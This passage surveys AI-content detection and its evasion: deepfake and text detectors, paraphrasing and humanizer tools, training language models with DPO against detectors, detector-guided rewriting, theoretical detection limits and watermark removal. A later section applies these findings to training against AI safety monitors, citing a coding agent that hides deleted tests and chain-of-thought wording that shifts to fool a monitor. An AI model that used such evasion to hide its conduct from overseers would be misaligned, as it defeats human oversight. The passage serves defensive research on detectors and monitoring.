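Newer image detectors can still be evaded. *RAID* (2025) tested seven and found that they generally resisted deliberate changes poorly, even those that did well on unaltered images. Changes aimed at one detector often worked on others of similar design. *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples* (2026) examined detectors that check how closely part of an image generator can rebuild a picture. Changes aimed at a detector built on one generator also worked against detectors built on two others. Keeping the exact detector secret therefore gives limited protection if an attacker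 can guess its type.

Attackers may not need specialist skills. *Naïve Exposure of Generative AI Capabilities Undermines Deepfake Detection* (2026) reports that traditional deepfake detectors became almost entirely ineffective when researchers reworked fakes with commercial services such as ChatGPT and Gemini. Detectors designed for fully AI-generated images generally held up better, but they were also much less effective on Gemini's versions.

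A high score on a fixed set of old fakes is weak evidence that a detector will work on new generators, and even weaker evidence that it will work against an opponent who adapts. The detector from 2020 would have passed a test on new generators but failed one in which attackers adapted to it. Anyone who buys a detector for use against determined opponents needs results from people who tried to defeat that product.

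### How much retraining recovers

If the detectors in these tests failed mainly because they were out of date, retraining them on recent fakes should fix most of the problem. Chandra and colleagues retrained the freely available detectors on 60% of their collection and tested them on the rest. The three audio detectors recovered to between 0.88 and 0.92 AUROC, and the best video detector rose from 0.63 to 0.82. Two of the image detectors barely improved, probably because the collection had too few images, and the paper gives two different figures for the third, 0.55 and 0.73.

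The best retrained audio and video detectors were nearly as accurate as the commercial products, so the companies' main advantage may be better training data. But even the best audio detector flagged 12% of real clips as fake and missed 18% of fakes. If one clip in 1,000 were fake, fewer than 1% of the detector's alerts would be correct.

The training and test material also came from the same sources in the same year, so these gains may not carry over to the next generator. Shykula and colleagues examined whether gains carry over between generators, using GenD-PE, the best detector in their study, which two of them had helped develop. They retrained it on videos from one generator at a time and tested it on all seven. Training on HunyuanVideo 1.5 raised its average AUROC from 0.76 to 0.82. Its AUROC rose from 0.77 to 0.96 on Veo 3.1 and from 0.67 to 0.97 on Grok Imagine, but stayed at about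 0.70 on Kling 3.0. Training on Wan 2.2 hardly changed the average, and training on LTX 2.3 lowered it to 0.72.

Training on fresh fakes can therefore help a great deal, but a developer may not know in advance which fakes will help. Using more varied training data is a sensible response. In *A Data-Centric Approach to Generalizable Speech Deepfake Detection* (2025), doing so raised the share of fakes caught from 76% to 92% for MiniMax, a commercial speech generator. That test used only synthetic speech, so it did not measure the false positive rate.

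None of these experiments tested a retrained detector against someone trying to fool it. Few ordinary fakes have been deliberately altered to evade detection, so retraining on them gives a detector little chance to learn to resist such changes.

Retraining a detector also takes months or years, while new designs for speech generators appear every month, according to *Vulnerabilities of Audio-Based Biometric Authentication Systems*. Hotmail could train a new spam filter in about an hour because its users labelled huge numbers of messages. Developers of deepfake detectors have to find or make examples of new fakes themselves, and until they do, their detectors are trained only on older ones.

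## Detectors of AI-written text and models trained to defeat them

Unlike developers of deepfake detectors, developers of text detectors can get new examples by prompting a chatbot, and the best products now catch nearly all undisguised AI-written text. But anyone who can query a detector can use its scores to train a language model to evade it.

### How the detectors work

A language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, writes by giving each possible next word a probability and choosing mostly among the likely ones. A detector can run a similar model over a finished text and check how predictable each word was. The usual measure is perplexity:

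perplexity = 1 / (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

Here pᵢ is the probability of word i given the words before it. If three words have probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the perplexity is 4, as if the model had chosen among four equally likely words each time. If the last word's probability were 1/1,000 instead, the perplexity would be 20. Low perplexity suggests that a machine wrote the text, because people choose surprising words more often.

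DetectGPT, a more elaborate test, rewords a passage slightly and checks whether it becomes less probable under a language model. AI-written text usually does, because the model that wrote it had already picked a likely wording, while the probability of human text changes little. Such tests need no training examples, but they work best with access to the model that wrote the text, which a teacher with a suspicious essay can rarely identify.

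A trained classifier learns from examples to distinguish human writing from AI writing. In *DAMAGE*, Masrour, Emi and Spero (2025) describe how their company, Pangram Labs, builds one. They collect human writing from before 2022 and have language models write a "mirror" of each document, on the same topic and of about the same length, so that the classifier can't rely on topic. They then train a model with about 12 billion parameters to tell the two apart. Next they run it over a large body of human writing and add the documents it wrongly flags, along with their mirrors, to the training data.

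Retrieval needs the company that runs the language model to log everything the model writes. The detector then searches the log for a passage with nearly the same meaning as the text being checked, which can work even after someone has reworded the text. However, Abdali, Anarfi and colleagues (*Decoding the AI Pen*, 2024) consider retrieval impractical because the log has to be huge and up to date. The log also holds users' private conversations, and it doesn't help with text from another company's model.

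A company can also watermark its model's text by making the model favour words from a secret list that changes with each word. The detector counts how many words come from the list. Like retrieval, watermarking fails if the writer uses a different model.

### Early detectors and false accusations

OpenAI released a classifier to detect AI-written text in January 2023, two months after ChatGPT. In the company's tests, it flagged 26% of AI-written text and 9% of human-written text. If one essay in ten were AI-written, about 24% of its flags would be correct. OpenAI withdrew the classifier that July because of its low accuracy.

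Non-native English writers faced a much higher risk of being falsely flagged. In *GPT Detectors Are Biased Against Non-Native English Writers*, Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2023) ran seven detectors on 91 essays written for TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers. On average, the detectors flagged 61% of the essays as AI-written, but they made almost no mistakes on essays by American schoolchildren. People writing in a second language tend to use more common words, which lowers perplexity. When the researchers had ChatGPT enrich the vocabulary of the TOEFL essays, the false positive rate fell to about 12%, so students could have reduced their risk of being falsely accused of using AI by using it to edit their essays.

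Even a low false positive rate may be too high for a school. *Language Model Detectors Are Easily Optimized Against* (Nicks, Mitchell and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Vanderbilt University, which disabled its detector in 2023 over a false positive rate of 1%. At that rate, a university that checked 50,000 honest essays a year would wrongly flag 500. Most flags could still be correct, because AI-written essays are much more common than fraudulent payments, but a false accusation of cheating does far more harm than a wrongly declined card.

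Someone can also cause a false accusation on purpose. *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) describes a teacher who asks a chatbot to paraphrase a student's honest essay. The chatbot's log then contains a close match to the essay, so the retrieval detector flags the student. This attack worked every time in the paper's experiments. The researchers also learned much of a watermark's secret list by querying the model a million times, which let a person write text that the detector attributed to the model.

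### Accuracy in 2025 and 2026

Detectors have become much better since then. In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, Jabarian and Imas (2025) tested three commercial detectors and an old one that OpenAI built for GPT-2, a 2019 language model. They used 1,992 human passages from before 2020, including news, reviews, novels and résumés, and had four language models write matching versions. They also ran the AI text through StealthGPT, a "humanizer", or tool that rewrites text to get it past detectors. The ranges in the table cover different kinds of writing and, for the misses, different language models.

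| Detector | Human text wrongly flagged | AI text missed | AI text missed after StealthGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0–0.8% | 0–2% | 0–5% |
| Originality.ai | 0–2.2% | 0–4.5% | 2–21% |
| GPTZero | 0–2.4% | 0–7% | 26–77% |
| OpenAI's GPT-2 detector | 31–78% | 1–51% | 15–95% |

These figures make the detectors look somewhat better than they are, because Jabarian and Imas chose the best threshold for each detector and kind of writing using the same passages they tested it on. With a fixed threshold of 0.5, Originality.ai missed 37% of the text by Claude Opus 4, although it still scored nearly all of that text higher than the human passages. GPTZero gave such extreme scores that its false positive rate was 0.7% at every threshold from 0.1 to 0.9. When the researchers required a rate of no more than 0.5%, GPTZero could meet that limit only by flagging nothing. Pangram met the same limit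 and missed less than 0.4% of AI text.

At the fixed threshold, Pangram labeled none of the 1,992 human passages as AI-written, which is compatible with a true false-positive rate of up to about 0.15%. The rate could be higher on new writing, because the human passages came from public collections. Pangram trains on public reviews, news and old novels, so some of the passages may have been in its training data.

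The research group Epoch AI tested the June 2026 versions of three detectors, Pangram, GPTZero and Originality.ai, on human writing and on text by Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of the 495 human passages as AI-written, and Originality.ai flagged 4%. When the models wrote from a simple prompt, the detectors missed 1% or less of the text. When the models were given five passages by a particular author and wrote something new in the same style, Pangram missed 10% of the imitations, GPTZero 11% and Originality.ai 18%. Each missed about a quarter or more of the imitations of scientific writing. These figures count verdicts of "mixed" authorship as misses. Counting them as catches lowers Pangram's overall miss rate on imitations to 6% and GPTZero's to 9%.

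Unlike deepfake detectors, the best text detectors work well on text from new generators. But neither study focused on non-native writers, so the low false positive rates don't show that the problem from 2023 has gone away. Epoch AI's imitation test shows how much a detector's miss rate can rise when a user with no access to the detector changes only the prompt.

### Paraphrasing and humanizers

Krishna, Song and colleagues (2023) found that they could defeat many detectors by having a second language model reword the text. Their paper, *Paraphrasing Evades Detectors of AI-Generated Text, but Retrieval Is an Effective Defense*, introduced DIPPER, an 11-billion-parameter paraphraser that cut the share of AI text DetectGPT caught from 70% to under 5%, at a false positive rate of 1%. Their own retrieval detector still caught between 80% and 97% of the paraphrased text.

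Sadasivan and colleagues then paraphrased text several times. The retrieval detector still caught nearly all of it after one round, but less than 60% after five. A watermark detector that had caught 99.8% of AI text at a 1% false positive rate caught 81% after one round with DIPPER and less than 20% after five. OpenAI's GPT-2 detector, a trained classifier, was harder to evade. It caught 92% of text that a small paraphraser had reworded once, and 80% when the attacker made ten versions and used the detector's scores to pick the best.

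The rewording lowered the quality of the text somewhat. Human raters gave 70% of DIPPER's repeated paraphrases at least four out of five for preserving the content, and 89% scored that high for grammar. This quality may be good enough for spam, but a student would want to check that an essay still made the same argument.

Paraphrasing alone works less well against some newer detectors, because the paraphraser is also a language model and its text has recognisable patterns. In *Detecting the Machine* (2026), light rewriting by a small model made ChatGPT's text easier to detect. Heavy rewriting moved many scores towards the threshold, but on one of the two collections every detector still had an AUROC of at least 0.857.

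Masrour and colleagues examined 19 humanizers and paraphrasing tools, many of them aimed at students. At a 5% false positive rate, GPTZero caught 99.7% of ordinary AI text but only about 60% of it once it had been humanized. Some tools inserted invented citations or meaningless phrases. GPT-4o judged the rewritten version more fluent than the original only 26% of the time for the best tools and 3% for the worst.

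Pangram resists humanizers better because the company trained it on their output. Its developers put both human and AI documents through the better humanizers and kept the original labels, so the detector had to learn to ignore the tools' effects. When they also included the worst tools, the detector wrongly flagged too much human text. StealthGPT was among the 19 tools they studied, so Pangram's good result in the independent test may partly reflect training on that tool.

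### Training a model against a detector

A paraphraser has to rework each text after a model writes it. Nicks and colleagues instead changed the model so that the detector failed to recognise its text as AI-written.

They started with Llama-2-7B, a freely available language model, and gave it the opening words of thousands of web pages. The model wrote two continuations of each, and a detector scored both. Whichever continuation looked more human to the detector became the preferred one. The researchers then trained the model on these pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO), which minimises this loss:

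loss = −log σ(β × [log (P_new(preferred) / P_old(preferred)) − log (P_new(other) / P_old(other))])

P_old and P_new are the probabilities that the model gives a text before and after training, and σ maps any number to one between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the preferred text becomes more likely and the other text less likely. A larger value of the constant β keeps the model closer to its original behaviour, because smaller changes in probability are then enough to bring the loss close to zero.

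This procedure only needs to know which of two texts the detector scored higher, not the exact scores or anything about the detector's internals. The researchers tried three values of β for each detector and kept the model that evaded it best, provided that perplexity on ordinary web pages rose by no more than 1 from its starting value of 8.7. Perplexity here measures how poorly the model predicts human text, so a small rise means that training did little damage.

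The table gives results for six of the detectors. Each median covers either a group of six open detectors or a group of four commercial detectors plus RoBERTa-large, the larger version of OpenAI's GPT-2 detector.

| Detector used in training | Its AUROC before | Its AUROC after | Group median before | Group median after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large (open) | 0.84 | 0.63 | 0.80 | 0.65 |
| Log probability (open) | 0.69 | 0.32 | 0.80 | 0.74 |
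| DetectGPT (open) | 0.81 | 0.47 | 0.80 | 0.53 |
| Originality.ai (commercial) | 0.99 | 0.62 | 0.75 | 0.62 |
| Winston AI (commercial) | 0.53 | 0.20 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| Sapling (commercial) | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.74 |

After the training, Winston AI usually rated the model's text as more human than text written by people. Sapling's performance barely changed, but it was already a fairly weak detector. The paper gives conflicting results for GPTZero, reporting its AUROC after training as 0.57 in one place and 0.16 in another.

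Models trained to evade one detector often evaded detectors not used in training. A model trained only against RoBERTa-large reduced Originality.ai's AUROC from 0.99 to 0.69, probably because Originality.ai also used a RoBERTa-like classifier. The same model had no effect on DetectGPT, which works differently. Training against log probability, a measure of how predictable text is, made a model's text slightly easier for RoBERTa-large to detect.

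Nicks and colleagues found that models trained to evade a hard-to-beat detector were generally the best at evading other detectors. They suggest that a strong detector relies on features that any accurate detector would use, so a model that removes those features evades the others too. A weak detector may have a quirk that the model can exploit without changing anything else. This explanation is plausible but not established, because DetectGPT didn't fit the pattern and the researchers compared only a handful of detectors.

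Text quality depended on β. With the middle setting, training against RoBERTa-large reduced the detector's AUROC to 0.62, and GPT-4 preferred the new model's text to the original's 52% of the time. With the loosest setting, AUROC fell to 0.28, but GPT-4 preferred the new text only 41% of the time. People liked the new text less than GPT-4 did. When they compared 182 pairs of texts, 61% of their judgements favoured the original model over one trained against Originality.ai. In the worst case, a model trained with a loose setting against GPTZero reduced the detector's AUROC to 0.06 by writing nonsense.

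The attack was also cheap. About 10,000 detector queries were enough to have a clear effect on RoBERTa-large, and that many queries to a commercial detector typically cost less than $150. Training took a few hours on ordinary hardware.

In a test designed to resemble a school assignment, researchers trained a small chat model for two hours to write stories that evaded Originality.ai. The detector's AUROC fell only from 0.94 to 0.85, but at a 1% false positive rate, the share of AI stories it caught fell from 89% to 32%. After a second round of training, the detector caught 23%.

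A language model trained to evade a detector on one task can also evade it on another. Nicks and colleagues trained a chat version of Llama-2 on general questions with answers written by ChatGPT, using the detector RoBERTa-large to choose the preferred answers. This training lowered the detector's AUROC on the model's essays from 0.83 to 0.43. Training on essays lowered it further, to 0.26. Doubling the length of the text raised the detector's AUROC from 0.84 to 0.92 for the original model, but only from 0.63 to 0.67 for a model trained to evade it.

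A detector's owner could restrict access to trusted users or replace the score with a verdict of "AI" or "human". Showing only the verdict would slow the attack, because two texts with the same verdict provide no training signal, but teachers could no longer tell a borderline verdict from a clear one. Nicks and colleagues concluded that schools and others should stop relying on text detectors.

That advice is based on detectors from 2023, and the best ones are now much more accurate. But the recent independent tests didn't include a model trained against the detector. Masrour and colleagues trained one against Pangram and report that their detector remained "fairly robust". This is encouraging, but they were testing their own product, and an outsider might train for longer or choose a better method.

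A model may also become harder to detect even if no detector is used in its training. *Stress-testing Machine Generated Text Detection* (2025) reports that about 7,000 training samples were enough to shift models' writing towards human style and significantly reduce detectors' accuracy. Random samples worked better than samples selected for their linguistic features, probably because they changed a wider range of traits in the models' writing. A developer who only wanted a chatbot to sound less robotic could therefore accidentally make its text harder to detect.

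### Rewriting with a detector as a guide

An attacker can also use a detector without training a model. Cheng, Sadasivan and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Paraphrasing*, had a language model rewrite AI text one word at a time. At each step, a detector scored the most likely next words, and the program kept the one that made the text look most human.

Paraphrasing guided by RoBERTa-large reduced the share of AI text that eight detectors caught by an average of 88% at a 1% false positive rate, compared with 30% for ordinary paraphrasing. MAGE, a strong classifier, went from catching 77% to 14%, and a watermark detector went from 100% to 13%. GPT-4o rated 87% of the rewritten texts at least four out of five for quality.

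Five of the eight detectors caught less than a third of AI text even before the attack, so the 88% is less dramatic than it sounds. None was a current commercial product. But the results for MAGE and the watermark show that guidance from one detector can help defeat much better ones. Cheng and colleagues think this happens because good detectors have to learn roughly the same patterns of human writing to avoid flagging it as AI-generated, so text that fits one detector's patterns tends to fit the others'.

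### The style that remains

If all detectors relied on the same features, training against one would eventually defeat them all. In *Attacks on Machine-Text Detectors Retain Stylistic Fingerprints*, Rivera Soto, Chen and Andrews (2025) found features that the usual training against detectors leaves almost unchanged. Their detector, StyleDetect, uses a neural network trained to recognise whether the same person wrote two texts on different topics. It compares a new text with 100 samples from a language model and flags the text if the styles are similar.

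The researchers repeated the DPO attack on three language models, targeting a predictability test called Fast-DetectGPT. Fast-DetectGPT's AUROC fell from 0.65 to 0.35, but StyleDetect's fell only from 0.97 to 0.96. Training directly against StyleDetect had no greater effect. StyleDetect had an advantage over Fast-DetectGPT because it used writing samples from the original, unmodified models. But a comparison detector that used the same samples and was based on meaning instead of style scored only about 0.66, so the samples alone don't explain the result.

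Rivera Soto and colleagues argue that human writing has no single style for a model to imitate. Training that only penalises machine-like text moves a model away from some of its habits, but doesn't make its writing resemble any particular person's. They tested this by building a rewriter that imitates one author from 16 samples and is also trained against a detector. It evaded every detector they tried, including StyleDetect, when the detector had only one short text to judge.

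Averaging a detector's scores over several texts from the same source restored detection, because random variation cancels out and a consistent difference in style remains. On Reddit comments, five samples were enough to detect the model trained against Fast-DetectGPT. The rewriter that imitates authors went undetected with up to 50 comments, but five samples were enough to detect it on blog posts, which were unlike its training data. The comments were short, so even 50 contained only a few thousand words.

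Teachers often have a student's earlier essays, and websites keep their users' posts, so combining samples is practical. But combining them works only if most come from the same source. If a student uses AI for one essay in ten, averaging all ten would mostly measure the student's own style.

### From hiding a style to hiding conduct

While spammers and fraudsters change individual messages and payments, Nicks and colleagues trained the generator itself, so everything it wrote afterwards was harder to detect without extra work. A developer who penalises a model in training whenever a monitor raises an alarm uses much the same procedure, in which the model makes thousands of scored attempts and there is usually a limit on how far it can move from its original behaviour. Training against text detectors is therefore the closest precedent for training against monitors.

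Text detectors differ from monitors mainly in that they look for a style rather than conduct. Everything a language model writes is AI-written, so the model can improve its score only by hiding the signs. A coding agent that loses reward for deleting tests can hide the deletion, but it can also stop deleting tests, which is what the developer wants. Training is more likely to produce concealment if deleting tests earns a high reward and the monitor is easy to fool.

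It can also be harder for an agent to hide its actions than its writing style, because it can reword its account of an action but still has to carry the action out. A monitor that relies on the wording of a chain of thought lacks this advantage, since training may change that wording as easily as it changes the style of an essay.

Nicks and colleagues could measure evasion because they knew which texts came from a model. A developer whose monitor stops raising alarms can't be sure whether the model is behaving well or evading the monitor, but can check with a second monitor kept out of training, preferably one that works differently from the first. A model trained against RoBERTa-large also learned to evade Originality.ai, so Originality.ai would have been a poor check on it, while DetectGPT was as accurate as before.

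Developers also have far more samples of a model's behaviour than a teacher has of a student's writing. They might detect a consistent change by combining thousands of records, even if it isn't visible in any single one. But a monitor that has to block a harmful action can't wait for thousands of records, and one act of sabotage would hardly change the average across them.

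## Mathematical limits on detecting generated content

Text detectors and the people who evade them may not stay evenly matched, because researchers have proved limits that apply to every possible detector. Most of the dispute about these proofs is over their assumptions and how often real cases meet them.

### The most any detector can achieve

Suppose a certain turn of phrase appears in 20% of AI-written passages and 10% of human ones, and the two kinds of writing are otherwise the same. A detector that flags the phrase catches 20% of AI text and wrongly flags 10% of human text. No other rule can widen that gap of 10 percentage points, because nothing else differs. The largest such gap between two distributions is their total variation distance, or TV. It is 0 if the distributions are identical, 1 if no text could come from both, and 0.1 in this example. For any detector at any threshold:

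true positive rate ≤ false positive rate + TV

*Who Wrote This?* (2026), an introduction to the mathematics of AI-text detection, gives the error rate of the best possible detector as ½(1 − TV) when half of all texts are AI-written. TV is the total variation distance between the distributions of human and AI text, which ranges from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). At a TV of 0.1, the best detector gets 45% of texts wrong, only slightly better than the 50% expected from guessing.

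Sadasivan and colleagues derived a limit on AUROC from the same inequality. If x is the false positive rate, the curve whose area AUROC measures can never rise above x + TV, or above 1, so:

AUROC ≤ ∫₀¹ min(x + TV, 1) dx = 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

The integral can be checked with a drawing. The line x + TV reaches the top of the unit square at x = 1 − TV. The part of the square above the line is a triangle with two sides of length 1 − TV, so the area below is 1 − (1 − TV)²/2, which equals 0.5 + TV − TV²/2. A TV of 0.1 gives 0.5 + 0.1 − 0.005 = 0.595, and a TV of 0.5 gives 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.125 = 0.875.

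| TV | Lowest possible error, if half the texts are AI-written | Highest possible AUROC | Most AI text a detector can catch at a 1% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 45% | 0.595 | 11% |
| 0.5 | 25% | 0.875 | 51% |
| 0.9 | 5% | 0.995 | 91% |

The last column is the most relevant for a school. A detector can catch 90% of AI essays while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones only if the total variation distance (TV) between the two is at least 0.89.

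These figures are upper limits, and the best possible detector may fall short of them. In the turn-of-phrase example, the best AUROC is only 0.55. It would reach 0.595 if a tenth of AI passages were of a kind no human writes, a tenth of human passages were of a kind the AI never writes, and the rest were indistinguishable. In general, the best detector's AUROC lies between 1/2 + TV/2 and the limit of Sadasivan and colleagues.

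### How far apart AI and human writing are

The formula doesn't give a value for TV. Sadasivan and colleagues expected it to shrink as language models improve at imitating human text. They trained small models on artificial sequences, for which they could calculate TV exactly, and found that the larger of these models imitated the sequences more closely. Their TV estimates for GPT-2 were also lower for larger versions of the model. They acknowledged that estimating TV for real text is extremely difficult, because any sample covers very few of the vast number of possible texts.

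A detector's results set a lower bound on TV. If a detector catches 90% of AI text and wrongly flags 1% of human text, TV must be at least 0.89. In tests by Jabarian and Imas, the detector Pangram missed less than 0.4% of AI text at a false positive rate of no more than 0.5%, which implies a TV of at least about 0.99 for those passages. Modern chatbots write much better than GPT-2, but their developers train them to be helpful, which doesn't require writing like a typical person.

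When a model is trained to evade a detector, the detector's failure doesn't show that it has reached the mathematical limit. After such training, Fast-DetectGPT did worse than guessing, but StyleDetect still had an AUROC of 0.96, which is possible only if the total variation distance (TV) between the model's writing and human writing is at least 0.72. The training had exploited one detector's weaknesses and left most of that difference in place.

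The limit can be much tighter for groups of people whose writing is closer to a model's. If the total variation distance between a model's essays and those of a particular group is 0.3, a detector that catches 90% of the model's essays must wrongly flag at least 60% of the group's. A low average false positive rate can hide this if the group is small.

*AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* (2026) points out that the theory treats the distribution of human writing as known, but a teacher with a single essay doesn't know how that student normally writes. The developer of a detector can get as much AI text as needed by querying the models, but can't collect as much writing as needed from every kind of student.

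### What more samples add

Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, replied that a detector often has more than one text to judge. A social media account, for example, may have posted thousands of times. If the n samples are independent and all come from the same source, the TV between the two possible collections is:

TV of n samples = 1 − exp(−n·I + o(n))

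Here I is the Chernoff information, which measures how easily the two distributions can be told apart, and o(n) is a term that grows more slowly than n. For distributions p and q, I is −log of the minimum, over α between 0 and 1, of the sum of p(x)^α × q(x)^(1−α) over all texts x. I is zero only if the distributions are identical. Otherwise the exponent becomes more negative as n grows, so TV approaches 1 exponentially fast.

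A simple counting test shows why. If TV is 0.1 per sample, there is some set of texts that the AI produces 10 percentage points more often than people do. Suppose 55% of AI samples and 45% of human samples belong to this set. Out of 1,000 samples, an AI should produce about 550 from the set and a person about 450, so the detector can flag any source with more than 500. Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of independent samples is likely to stray, puts the chance of each kind of error at no more than:

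exp(−n × TV²/2) = exp(−1,000 × 0.01/2) = exp(−5) ≈ 0.0067

The total variation distance for the combined samples is therefore at least 1 − 2 × 0.0067, or 0.986, so the best detector's AUROC is at least 0.993, compared with at most 0.595 for one sample.

With only 100 samples, Hoeffding's inequality gives no useful guarantee, and the counting test in this example would be wrong about one time in six. The number of samples needed grows with 1/TV², so halving the TV between model and human writing quadruples it. At a TV of 0.01 per sample, the same guarantee requires 100,000 samples.

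In one experiment, Chakraborty and colleagues gave a simple classifier two passages from the same source instead of one, and its AUROC rose from 0.73 to 0.97. This gain is surprisingly large, because averaging two scores would raise the AUROC only to about 0.81 if single-passage scores followed bell curves of equal width. The researchers had also rebuilt the training set from pairs of passages, which may account for some of the difference. In their other tests, existing detectors also improved steadily as passages got longer. Paraphrasing lowered performance by about 15%, but longer passages still helped.

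Sadasivan and colleagues objected that the samples are rarely independent. Sentences in one document share a topic, an author and a style, so the hundredth sentence adds less information than the first. Suppose 1,000 passages come from 20 documents of 50 passages each, and the correlation within a document is 0.2. The passages then carry about as much information as 1,000/(1 + 49 × 0.2), or 93, independent passages, by a standard formula from survey statistics. Chakraborty and colleagues had allowed for dependence in a second theorem, in which the number of samples needed rises with the correlation.

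*Who Wrote This?* explains that additional text never makes the best possible detector worse, but the detector's error may not approach zero however much text is added. For example, a model might write one document in ten in a style no human uses and be indistinguishable from a person in the other nine. The total variation distance (TV) between the model's documents and human ones is then 0.1, however long the documents are. The model chooses the style only once per document, so the detector would need more documents to do better.

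An opponent can also limit the number of samples available to the detector. If the total variation distance (TV) between human and AI text is 0.1 per message, a spammer who sends only five independent messages from each account keeps the combined TV at or below 1 − 0.9⁵, or 0.41. *Advancing Machine-Generated Text Detection from an Easy to Hard Supervision Perspective* (2025) derives a similar ceiling for longer texts. For n independent samples, AUROC ≤ 1 − ½(1 − TV)²ⁿ, which is 0.83 for the five messages. At a 1% false positive rate, the detector could flag at most 42% of the spammer's accounts as AI-generated.

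Mixing AI text with human text is even more effective. If only one post in ten is AI-written, the TV per post falls to a tenth, and the counting test needs 100 times as many posts for its guarantee to hold. *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023), a survey, notes that an investigator can prompt a chatbot repeatedly for more samples but can't get more samples of a class's essays.

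### How a watermark escapes the first limit

A language model picks its words with a pseudorandom generator, which turns a short starting number, the seed, into a long sequence that looks random. For a given seed, the model gives only one answer to each prompt. Some researchers argued that this makes the true TV between AI and human text almost 1, since a person is very unlikely to write exactly that answer. Sadasivan and colleagues replied that a detector without the seed can't exploit this in any practical amount of computing time, and proved that their limit still holds for such detectors, apart from a negligible correction.

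A watermark is a hidden statistical signal that the generator adds to its output, such as a preference for words on a secret list, and that the detector finds with a secret key. Suppose the list holds a random half of all possible next words at each step. In 200 words of human writing, about 100 should be on the list, give or take 7. The chance that at least 130 would be is less than one in 50,000.

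The developer can calculate this false positive rate without knowing how people write, because the randomness is in the key, so a watermark avoids the problem of the unknown student. Some schemes also leave the distribution of the model's text unchanged when averaged over all possible keys. Someone without the key then sees ordinary AI text, but for a detector with the key, TV can be close to 1.

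A text watermark works by making a model favour some words over others. If a prompt has only one good answer, such as the solution to a set of equations in a fixed format, the model can't do this without giving a worse answer. Longer and less predictable texts carry more evidence of a watermark.

Google's SynthID-Text shows that a company can watermark text on a large scale. *Watermarking* (2026) describes how Google tested it on about 20 million live responses from its Gemini chatbot and found no statistically significant decline in user feedback. The system gives candidate words pseudorandom scores, generally based on the four preceding tokens (words or parts of words), and runs a tournament between them over several rounds.

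### Can every watermark be removed?

*Watermarks in the Sand* (Zhang, Edelman and colleagues, 2023) defines a strong watermark as one that an attacker with limited computing power can't remove without making the output much worse. A weak watermark only has to survive specified changes, such as small edits. The paper proves that strong watermarks are impossible under two assumptions, even if the attacker doesn't know the key or which scheme the developer uses.

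They assume that the attacker can judge how well an output answers the prompt. They also assume that the attacker can make random changes that have a reasonable chance of preserving quality, and that enough of these changes turn any good answer into a more or less random good answer, a property mathematicians call mixing. An attacker who makes many changes and rejects those that lower the quality ends up with a good answer that no longer depends on the watermark key. The detector's chance of flagging that answer is then no higher than its false positive rate, the rate at which it flags unmarked text. A useful watermark needs a low false positive rate, but the lower the rate, the more likely the attacker is to succeed.

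The attacker doesn't have to preserve the meaning. A student cheating with a chatbot doesn't need a reworded version of its essay if a different essay would get the same grade. This makes the attack easier than paraphrasing, but less useful to someone who needs to keep a particular message.

Zhang and colleagues defended the first assumption by arguing that checking an answer is usually easier than writing one, so a model that can write a good answer should also be able to recognise one. They defended the second by pointing out that a watermark requires many good answers to choose from. They expected both assumptions to become easier to satisfy as AI models improve. In their experiments, the attack removed three text watermarks. For one, the average detection score fell from 6.2 standard deviations above chance to 1.6, just below the usual cut-off of 1.645. GPT-4 rated the altered texts only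 slightly worse than the originals.

Harel-Canada, Erol and colleagues (2025), in *Sandcastles in the Storm*, tested both assumptions and found them doubtful in practice. They applied up to 1,000 changes to watermarked texts, then asked language models which of two original texts each result had come from. In all 4,555 tests, one of the models identified the correct original, so the texts had not mixed fully. The best automatic judge of quality scored only 77% against human judgements, and it was too expensive to use at every step of an attack.

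The attacks removed the watermark 26% of the time on average. The success rate fell to about 10% after people checked whether the altered texts were still as good as the originals. It ranged from zero for several methods to 49% for sentence-by-sentence rewriting of text with one particular watermark.

The test for mixing is stricter than an attacker needs, because a quarter of the altered texts had lost the watermark even though all of them retained traces of their origin. The results on quality are a stronger objection, but they come from ten volunteers who judged at most 20 texts for each combination of watermark and method, and from automatic judges that were models from 2024 or earlier. Harel-Canada and colleagues acknowledged that better judges could make the attack viable, as Zhang and colleagues had predicted.

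A deeper obstacle may be that two excellent stories written for the same prompt have nothing between them except muddled mixtures of the two. An attacker who rejects every change that lowers the quality could then never get from one to the other. If good answers are separated like this, the theorem doesn't apply as stated, though an attacker could accept a temporary drop in quality or make larger changes.

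Neither side claims that watermarks are useless or that they stop everyone. Zhang and colleagues accept that a weak watermark can make cheating less convenient, trace exact copies and help developers keep AI-written text out of their training data.

### Tests of deployed watermarks

Tests of SynthID-Text after paraphrasing have given very different results, partly because the texts differed in length. In *BiMark* (2025), the detector caught 97% of watermarked 50-token texts before light paraphrasing and 50% after it. For 300-token texts, the share fell only from 100% to 97%. This agrees with the theory, since a longer text contains more samples of the signal.

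*AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness* (2026) reports much worse results. Paraphrasing removed the SynthID watermark from 58 of the 59 texts in which the detector had found it. The test used a research version of SynthID, not Google's live system. That version detected only 20% of the marked texts even before paraphrasing, so most of the marks were weak to begin with. Its false positive rate was 5.4%, far too high for evidence in court.

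*Improving Detection of Watermarked Language Models* (2025) reports that paraphrasing also defeated older watermarking schemes. For two of them, detection accuracy fell to about 50%, no better than guessing. Binoculars, a detector that doesn't use watermarks, still classified about 77% of the same texts correctly. Removing a watermark may therefore leave other signs of AI writing in place, and a developer can benefit from using both kinds of detector.

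Image watermarks face the same threat. *SynthID-Image* (2025), Google's account of its deployed image watermark, covers attackers who remove the mark or forge it to blame someone else for an image. Google adds the watermark after the image is generated, so an attacker who obtained both the original and the marked version would find the attack much easier. *MarkNull* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports an attack on this watermark that succeeded every time and kept visual quality high, without access to Google's detector or knowledge of its design.

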